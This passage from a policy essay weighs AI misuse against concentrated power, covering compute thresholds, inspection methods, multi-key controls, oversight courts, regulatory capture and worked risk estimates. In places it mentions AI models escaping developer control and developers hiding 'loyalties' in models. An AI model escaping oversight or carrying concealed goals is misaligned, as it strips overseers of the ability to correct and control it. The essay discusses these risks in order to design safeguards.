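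A numerical limit is also harder to stretch than one that depends on a word like "relevant". After the September 2001 attacks, the Patriot Act let the US government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted that this covered the daily call records of entire telephone companies, because investigators might later need any of them. A treaty that let inspectors visit any site "relevant to dangerous AI" could easily be read just as broadly.

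A threshold that must keep falling to block a fixed capability would cover start-ups and universities within about three years. A mandate to slow frontier AI development can stay narrow for much longer.

### Checking without looking

Inspectors who can see everything in a data centre could steal its models or pass one company's plans to another. Sastry and colleagues hope for technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation obeyed the rules, perhaps with a single yes or no. Arms-control researchers have developed something similar for nuclear warheads, called an information barrier. A sealed device measures the warhead's radiation and compares it with what inspectors should expect under the agreement. It then shows only a green or red light, because the measurements could reveal the warhead's design.

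Both sides have to trust the device. The host may fear that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green every time. Even a device that works as intended can reveal a lot if inspectors are allowed to ask any question, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. This technology is still unproven for AI.

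Chemical weapons inspectors use a simpler method called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. The host may, however, remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to detecting banned substances. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

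By 2023, inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But in the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, despite several accusations of cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet in 2017 international investigators found that it had used sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

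Powerful members have also weakened the inspectors. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the United States does not let samples leave the country for analysis. In 2002 it led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the inspecting organisation, and an international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful. This history is good evidence that inspections can protect secrets, but much weaker evidence that inspectors with such limited powers can stop a determined state.

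Managed access would also be too slow for AI. A host can keep a challenge team out of the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, which is long enough to copy a model's weights or, at the largest sites, to finish a forbidden training run. Chip inspectors would need permanent monitoring equipment at large sites, agreed on before any dispute.

### Several keys

Sastry and colleagues describe a speculative design in which chips would start a very large training run only after several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, had signed the request cryptographically. The authority itself could also be required to get several parties' signatures before taking certain actions, such as switching off a country's data centres.

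Suppose each of five keyholders has an independent 10% chance of approving an abusive order, perhaps because of a bribe or a threat, and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one.

| Keys needed | Chance that an abusive order goes through | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule protects well against both dangers as long as the keyholders are independent. If one president appoints all five, or one manufacturer can change the lock's software, the extra keys add almost no protection. Sastry and colleagues compare their design to the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, which stop officers from using a weapon without authorisation. Those locks do not restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

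Sastry and colleagues note that anyone with a veto over large training runs could block useful technical advances. A keyholder could also withhold its consent until it received unrelated favours. An authority could reduce both problems by requiring more keys for more drastic orders. With five keyholders, for example, any one might be able to freeze a suspicious training run for two weeks, but only a majority could extend the freeze, and only all five could order the destruction of equipment. One keyholder could then pause a dangerous run while the others decided what to do, and a mistaken freeze would end after two weeks unless a majority extended it.

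### Courts and expiry dates

The American telephone programme had several limits of this kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting call records in bulk in October 2001. The records showed the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. From 2006, the programme could continue only if the secret court renewed it about every 90 days. Analysts could search for a number only if they had reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. Congress had also put an expiry date on the underlying law.

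For years these limits worked badly. In 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard. Even a proper search could cover more than 420,000 numbers if each person had 75 new contacts, because analysts could follow a suspect's contacts, their contacts and the contacts of those people. The judges heard only the government's side and did not write a full opinion explaining the programme's legal basis until 2013. Congress repeatedly extended the law while the programme was secret.

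That changed in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reviewed the programme and published its findings in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. One of them argued that a programme could be valuable even if it had not yet stopped a plot.

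In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Congress had to vote because the law was due to expire a few weeks later, and this time it ended bulk collection. The court and the expiry date helped end the practice, but only after a leak, and almost fourteen years after the programme began.

Sastry and colleagues recommend judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors and public reports for any authority over compute. They also recommend that it review its thresholds at least once a year. The telephone case suggests adding a lawyer who argues against the authority in every secret hearing, and a separate body that measures whether its powers are useful. An AI inspectorate could publish how many forbidden training runs it had found and how many permitted ones it had stopped. But governments can disable the bodies that oversee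 them. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the oversight board, leaving it with too few members to conduct official business.

Expiry dates carry their own risk. A legislature that accidentally lets surveillance powers lapse can restore them a month later, but if the power to block dangerous models lapses for a month, a developer could publish one in that time. It is safer to keep the basic ban on publishing such models in force and let the intrusive powers used to enforce it expire unless legislators renew them.

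### Sharing benefits and keeping rivals

An authority is less dangerous if it doesn't have the best AI to itself. A treaty could guarantee every member access to advanced models for medicine, science and business, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises civilian nuclear technology. This would also give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join.

Giving members the weights of a dangerous model would increase the number of capable actors. In a similar case, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it to build its first nuclear device, tested in 1974. Access through a company's service avoids this problem, but whoever runs the service can cut a country off, and that threat grows as the country's hospitals and banks come to depend on the service. Having several suppliers in different countries would weaken the threat,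 provided they did not all answer to the same authority.

Another advantage of keeping several developers under common rules is that they would have the money and expertise to challenge the authority in court. But the authority would depend on them for technical knowledge, and if its staff cannot judge whether a training run is dangerous, it will tend to accept what the developers tell it.

### Who writes the rules

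The leading AI companies have been asking for binding limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for some form of outside limit or oversight. Critics doubt that the companies should design these controls.

The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he believes that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every proposal in Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, as bank supervisors do in banks, but bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose severe penalties. Evaluators without that backing would either earn industry salaries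 paid by people invested in the company, or earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, told his followers that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, but that the plan does not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Exempting small training runs would answer most of this objection until the exemption threshold has to fall. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that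 Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. That can work for ordinary harms, but as Sastry and colleagues point out, no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

Regulatory capture has happened in other industries. According to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines in 40 years. Capture would be harder to detect in a body meant to keep the number of AI developers small, because a record that was evidence of failure in an airline regulator could look like success.

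Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that when one company adopts responsible practices, others copy them. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying he wants a law because nothing else can make every company comply. They also report that Anthropic recently postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei's November outline partly answers Karpf's objection because it would give evaluators legal backing, but a legal requirement does not settle who chooses and pays them.

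A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published in October, shows how hard it is to limit an authority without making it useless. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

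These provisions would protect a company from a president who wanted to punish it, and Anthropic has reason to fear such punishment after its dispute with the Pentagon. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and users, but would not be required to consider the harm of allowing it. Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

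A law could make judicial review less lopsided by telling the court to weigh both kinds of harm and letting the regulator freeze a release for a few weeks while the court decides. The freeze matters because, as Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI can change enormously in the time Congress takes to act, even though governments usually do best not to use their powers hastily.

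A remedy for weak audits has also been tested. The draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists went further by assigning pollution auditors to factories at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Evaluating AI is harder than measuring pollution, but a company's power to choose its auditor creates the same temptation to report falsely.

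### When ordinary hardware is enough

Suppose a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen runs on a gaming computer, and somebody has published its weights. Dangerous models don't have to be large. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, according to Sastry and colleagues.

A mandate limited to large sites fails if a dangerous model can run on a home computer, because inspectors have no reason to visit homes. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute cannot reliably restrict such models. A government could instead require every computer to check its files against a list of forbidden models and report only matches.

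Apple proposed a similar check in August 2021. Before uploading photos to Apple's online storage, iPhones would have compared them with a list of known images of child abuse, and alerted the company after about 30 matches. Security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A list of forbidden models would also be easier to evade, since a user can alter the weights slightly without making the model less useful. To recognise an altered copy, the computer would have to monitor what the model was helping its user to do, which would mean reading everyone's conversations even if it reported only a yes or no.

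Courts could not keep up either. If two billion computers each raised one false alarm every ten years, there would be about 550,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take about 23,000 judges working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Keyholders could approve the general rules for searches, but not each search. Expiry dates would be much less effective, because the published weights would be just as dangerous at every renewal.

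The authority's mandate can stay narrow if an attack still requires something scarce besides compute. To prevent a biological attack, for example, the authority could inspect suppliers of synthetic DNA and leave personal computers alone. An attack on software requires no such materials, so protection would have to come from better defences. Sastry and colleagues recommend using large, well-controlled AI systems to build those defences before dangerous models can run on hardware that nobody controls.

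If an attack needed nothing scarce and no defence worked, the authority would have to watch people directly. Bostrom suggests requiring several parties' consent. He also suggests releasing only the information that an official legitimately needs, though he leaves open how likely this is to work in practice. Public reports, independent courts and the existence of other countries would still offer some protection, but they would limit only how officials used the information, because the authority would have to collect it about everyone to do its job.

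## Weighing misuse against tyranny

Watching everyone might still be worth it if it prevented a terrible enough attack. To decide, a society would have to compare how likely a catastrophe and a tyranny are, how bad each would be, how long each would last and whether people could recover from it.

### Probability, severity and duration

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Each expert rated the risks they knew best, read other people's anonymous reasons and could then revise their ratings. On average, they estimated a 21% chance for weapons and cyberattacks and an 18% chance for concentrated power, assuming governments and companies took no new precautions.

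These figures don't show that the two dangers are about equally serious. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths. Their definition of concentrated power also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high probability without expecting a dictator. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period.

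Duration can matter more than probability. Suppose a catastrophe kills 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and each loses 40 years, for a total of 48 billion years of life. A tyranny over 8 billion people that lasts 25 years affects 200 billion years of life, so it would do as much harm if it made each year about a quarter less worth living. If it lasted a thousand years, making each year 0.6% less worth living would be enough. This ignores the people a tyranny kills and the ruin a catastrophe leaves behind, but neither would change the result as much as the difference between 25 years and a thousand.

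Nobody knows how bad life under an AI-backed tyranny would be. Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* that twentieth-century regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, so a secure ruler could be much milder. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further and suggests that most people might live very well, because AI would make a comfortable life so cheap that a few slightly generous rulers could provide it for everyone. A commenter answers that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, often more than they enjoy helping them, and gives North Korea as an example. Even if the first rulers were generous, their subjects would have no way to ensure that later rulers were too.

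It is also unclear how long such a regime would last. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan asks whether earlier totalitarian regimes fell quickly because of an inherent weakness or by luck. If it was luck, he considers totalitarianism one of the most important global risks to prevent. A reader of Econlib (2005) suggested that ancient Egypt lasted thousands of years without outside pressure, but Egypt went through about thirty dynasties and several long periods of disorder. Caplan puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts at least a thousand years at 5%. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a much lower probability because most long-lasting regimes would not last forever, so the two estimates partly measure different things.

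Anyone who predicts permanent tyranny also has to explain what would stop people from ending it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about concentrated power in general. Showing that a few people have gained great influence is not enough, since courts, elections, rivals or rebellion might later take it away.

### Extinction or permanent tyranny

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts extinction and permanent tyranny in the same category. For Ord, an existential catastrophe locks humanity into a bad set of futures, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" with little or no value. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

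A tyranny would not be an existential catastrophe either if it eventually ended and left humanity's prospects intact. Ord calls this a "dark age" in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes. But a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, even if it didn't last millions of years, if it survived until something else destroyed humanity or if it left people much more likely to die out than to recover.

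The usual reason for ranking extinction as worse is that people under a tyranny might one day escape. If they had a 10% chance of escaping with their prospects intact, a tenth of the future's expected value would survive, whereas extinction leaves nothing. The physicist Arthur Compton held an extreme version of this view when he considered the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporise the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

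Others think permanent tyranny could be worse, because life under it might be worse than not existing. Some philosophers also accept an asymmetry principle, under which adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy ones does not make it better. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, a reply to Ord, points out that people with this view may still care a great deal about existential risk, but would focus on preventing dystopias rather than extinction.

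In his 2008 Econlib post, Caplan values a risk by its cost to the people alive now. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk to 7 billion people costs $70 billion. One reader objected that the end of civilisation would also prevent a future that might last billions of years. Caplan uses history to argue against emergency measures, writing that countries that "did nothing" about poverty often became rich through gradual growth, while those that waged total war on it often starved. This is a good warning about grand programmes but a poor guide to engineered pandemics, which usually won't shrink by themselves if a country does nothing.

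The ranking can change what a government should do. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance that it will lose control of the system and endanger humanity's survival. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which will end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will go ahead. But if the whole 20% were the chance of Chinese dominance, and dominance were less than half as bad as extinction, it should hold back.

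*Democratising Risk* objects to any definition of existential risk based on lost value, because the definition will reflect the values of whoever writes it. It recommends studying the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the question of what makes a society good. People who disagree about ethics could then share probability estimates more easily. A government choosing between surveillance and a higher risk of attack would still have to rank the outcomes, but it could at least do so openly.

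### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that over the next 50 years the chance of a lasting tyranny is 25% with one capable actor, 8% with three and 1% with twenty. Each actor also has some chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The table uses only invented inputs and gives the chance that at least one of the two disasters happens within the 50 years.

| Yearly chance that each actor causes a catastrophe | One actor | Three actors | Twenty actors |
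|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 32% | 32% | 87% |
| 0.05% | 27% | 15% | 40% |
| 0.005% | 25% | 9% | 6% |

Of these three options, one actor is safest if the yearly chance is above about 0.2%, twenty are safest if it is below about 0.009%, and three are safest in between. Nobody has measured this chance, and the uncertainty about it is far larger than the factor of 24 between the two thresholds.

The example assumes that the actors behave independently, that a catastrophe does not affect the chance of tyranny, that both disasters are equally bad, and that the rates stay constant for 50 years. Changing only the third assumption can change the best number of actors. In the middle row, that number is three when the disasters are equally bad. If tyranny is ten times as bad as the catastrophe, perhaps because people could recover from the catastrophe, the best number is twenty. If the catastrophe is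 ten times as bad as tyranny, perhaps because it means extinction, the best number is one. Three remains best only if tyranny is between about 0.3 and 4.6 times as bad as the catastrophe.

The constant rates are also unrealistic. In his November essay, Amodei argues that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. Safeguards could move a society from the top row of the table to the bottom one without changing the number of actors.

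Twenty is also very small compared with the number of actors who could download a published model. With a million capable actors, even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of a catastrophe over 50 years would be 5%.

### Whether the tradeoff is real

In the example, a lower risk of catastrophe always comes with a higher risk of tyranny because only the number of actors changes. In reality, the two dangers mostly come from different people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains that he worries about large actors seizing power, since doing so requires overcoming everyone else, and about small actors causing destruction, since some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. So a measure aimed at one group need not strengthen the other.

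*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that control is not always zero-sum. A government can use AI to gain control at its people's expense, but several parties can also lose control together. For example, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, so a failure in their services could affect many customers at once.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also expected some precautions to reduce both risks. When they assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, their average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for concentrated power. The survey did not specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

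Some measures plausibly lower both risks:

- Strong security for model weights keeps them from terrorists, and also from a general or executive who wants a private copy for a coup.
- Outside evaluators who look for hidden loyalties as well as dangerous skills make it harder for a developer to plan a seizure of power in secret.
- Vaccines, masks and clean indoor air reduce the damage from an attack without giving anyone new power over the people they protect.
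- A verified agreement between rival governments can reduce the pressure to skip safety tests and to put armies under automated command.

The people in charge can abuse even these measures. For instance, a security service that guards model weights could spy on the laboratory's critics.

Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other. Merging the last few developers may prevent some accidents and thefts, but it removes the rivals who could expose an abuse. Scanning everyone's computer for forbidden models would stop some attackers, but it would also let officials see into people's private lives. Publishing a dangerous model's weights has the opposite effect, weakening any monopoly but helping anyone who wants to commit a massacre. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted bioterrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*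 argues that a global government would probably increase existential risk overall.

A hostile race to be the only power raises both risks. Katzke and Futerman start from its supporters' belief that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system that can defeat the strongest armies would also be disastrous. And if the project's leaders keep control, they will have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so winning could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

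Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States might lose a race to superintelligence. They do not think China is yet determined to race, so an American crash programme intended to win could provoke China into competing.

States can avoid this if each expects the others to hold back. Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. But if being the only one to race were worth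 9 instead of 2, q would have to be above 50%. Inspections help by giving each state more reason to expect restraint from the other.

### Concentrating control for a while

Another way to avoid the tradeoff would be to let one government or project hold the strongest AI only until society has better defences, and then let others build it. Few people could use it for attacks in the early years, and later generations would not live under a monopoly.

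The worked example can be extended to test this. Suppose defences take five years to build and then cut each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.005%. With twenty actors throughout, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 10%. With one actor for the first five years and twenty afterwards, it is 8%, provided the first actor gives up its monopoly. This temporary monopoly is worse than having twenty actors from the start if there is more than about a 2% chance that the first actor refuses and becomes a lasting tyranny. That threshold rises to 15% if each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe before the defences arrive is 0.2%, because the early years are then more dangerous.

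The holder of a temporary monopoly would have strong reasons not to give it up. It would probably know best whether defences were ready, so it could keep saying they were not. If attack keeps its advantage over defence, that might even be true, and the monopoly would have no natural end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that a leading country or company could also use a temporary advantage to seize new sources of power and make its dominance permanent.

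Expiry dates have sometimes worked. Britain's Parliament postponed elections during the Second World War by extending its own term one year at a time. It held an election in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and Winston Churchill lost office. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years, but by then every member of parliament owed their seat to the Nazis, and they renewed it. Churchill faced rival parties, a free press and an army that would not have kept him in office, while Hitler had destroyed the institutions that could have refused him.

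Governments have occasionally given up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Soviet-backed threat on its borders faded and its leaders sought to end the country's isolation. Ukraine never had full control of the Soviet warheads on its territory, but it sent them to Russia by 1996 in return for promises to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea. A future government deciding whether to give up exclusive AI would know about both cases, and Ukraine's is a strong argument for keeping it.

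These cases suggest that a temporary monopoly is safest when the holder still depends on people who can refuse to cooperate and would gain from giving up control. AI could remove that dependence, so a safer design would never give one party full control. Several countries could each host part of the necessary hardware, an outside body could decide when defences were ready, and the holder's exclusive rights could lapse unless the other countries renewed them. The holder's leaders might also need a guarantee of their safety after they gave up control. None of this would work if the holder could build new data centres in secret or defeat the other parties' armies.

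Sharing the temporary advantage would avoid some of these difficulties. In the extended example, starting with three actors for five years and then expanding to twenty actors gives a 7% chance of disaster, compared with 8% when starting with one. Three independent actors can also watch each other, though they might agree to exclude everyone else permanently.

### Which beliefs lead to which policy

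Strict restriction is reasonable for someone who believes that many people would carry out a massacre if they could, that one attack might end civilisation, and that defences will come too late or never. They must also believe that governments can keep the technology scarce, and that the controlling authority will either stay within its limits or eventually lose power. Someone who considers extinction far worse than any other outcome can accept a considerable risk of tyranny to avoid it, as Compton did. But if model weights leak anyway, restriction creates that risk without preventing misuse.

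The case for a few cooperating developers appeals to people who fear both a single project and a race among many. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power that control of AGI would bring, which counts heavily against a single project. Someone who agrees, but also thinks that twenty racing developers would soon cause a disaster, should want several developers under common rules. They would need to believe that inspectors can detect cheating and that the developers would stay independent enough to expose each other. If the developers merely formed a cartel, the public would get the disadvantages of a monopoly with less protection from accidents. Supporters would also have to expect a slower pace to be useful. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

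Broad access makes sense to someone who expects few serious attacks, thinks defences will improve at least as fast as the means of attack, and believes that power over AI would be very hard to take back. The case for it is stronger if restrictions would fail within months. Someone who accepts the asymmetry principle might prefer broad access even at a higher risk of extinction, as long as it made a miserable, permanent tyranny less likely.

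The same person can reach different conclusions about different AI abilities. Someone who trusts software defences but not vaccines could support publishing a model that finds security flaws and oppose publishing one that helps make pathogens. If one model does both, they have to decide whether the benefit to software security outweighs the biological danger, or ask the developer to remove the biological ability before publishing the model.
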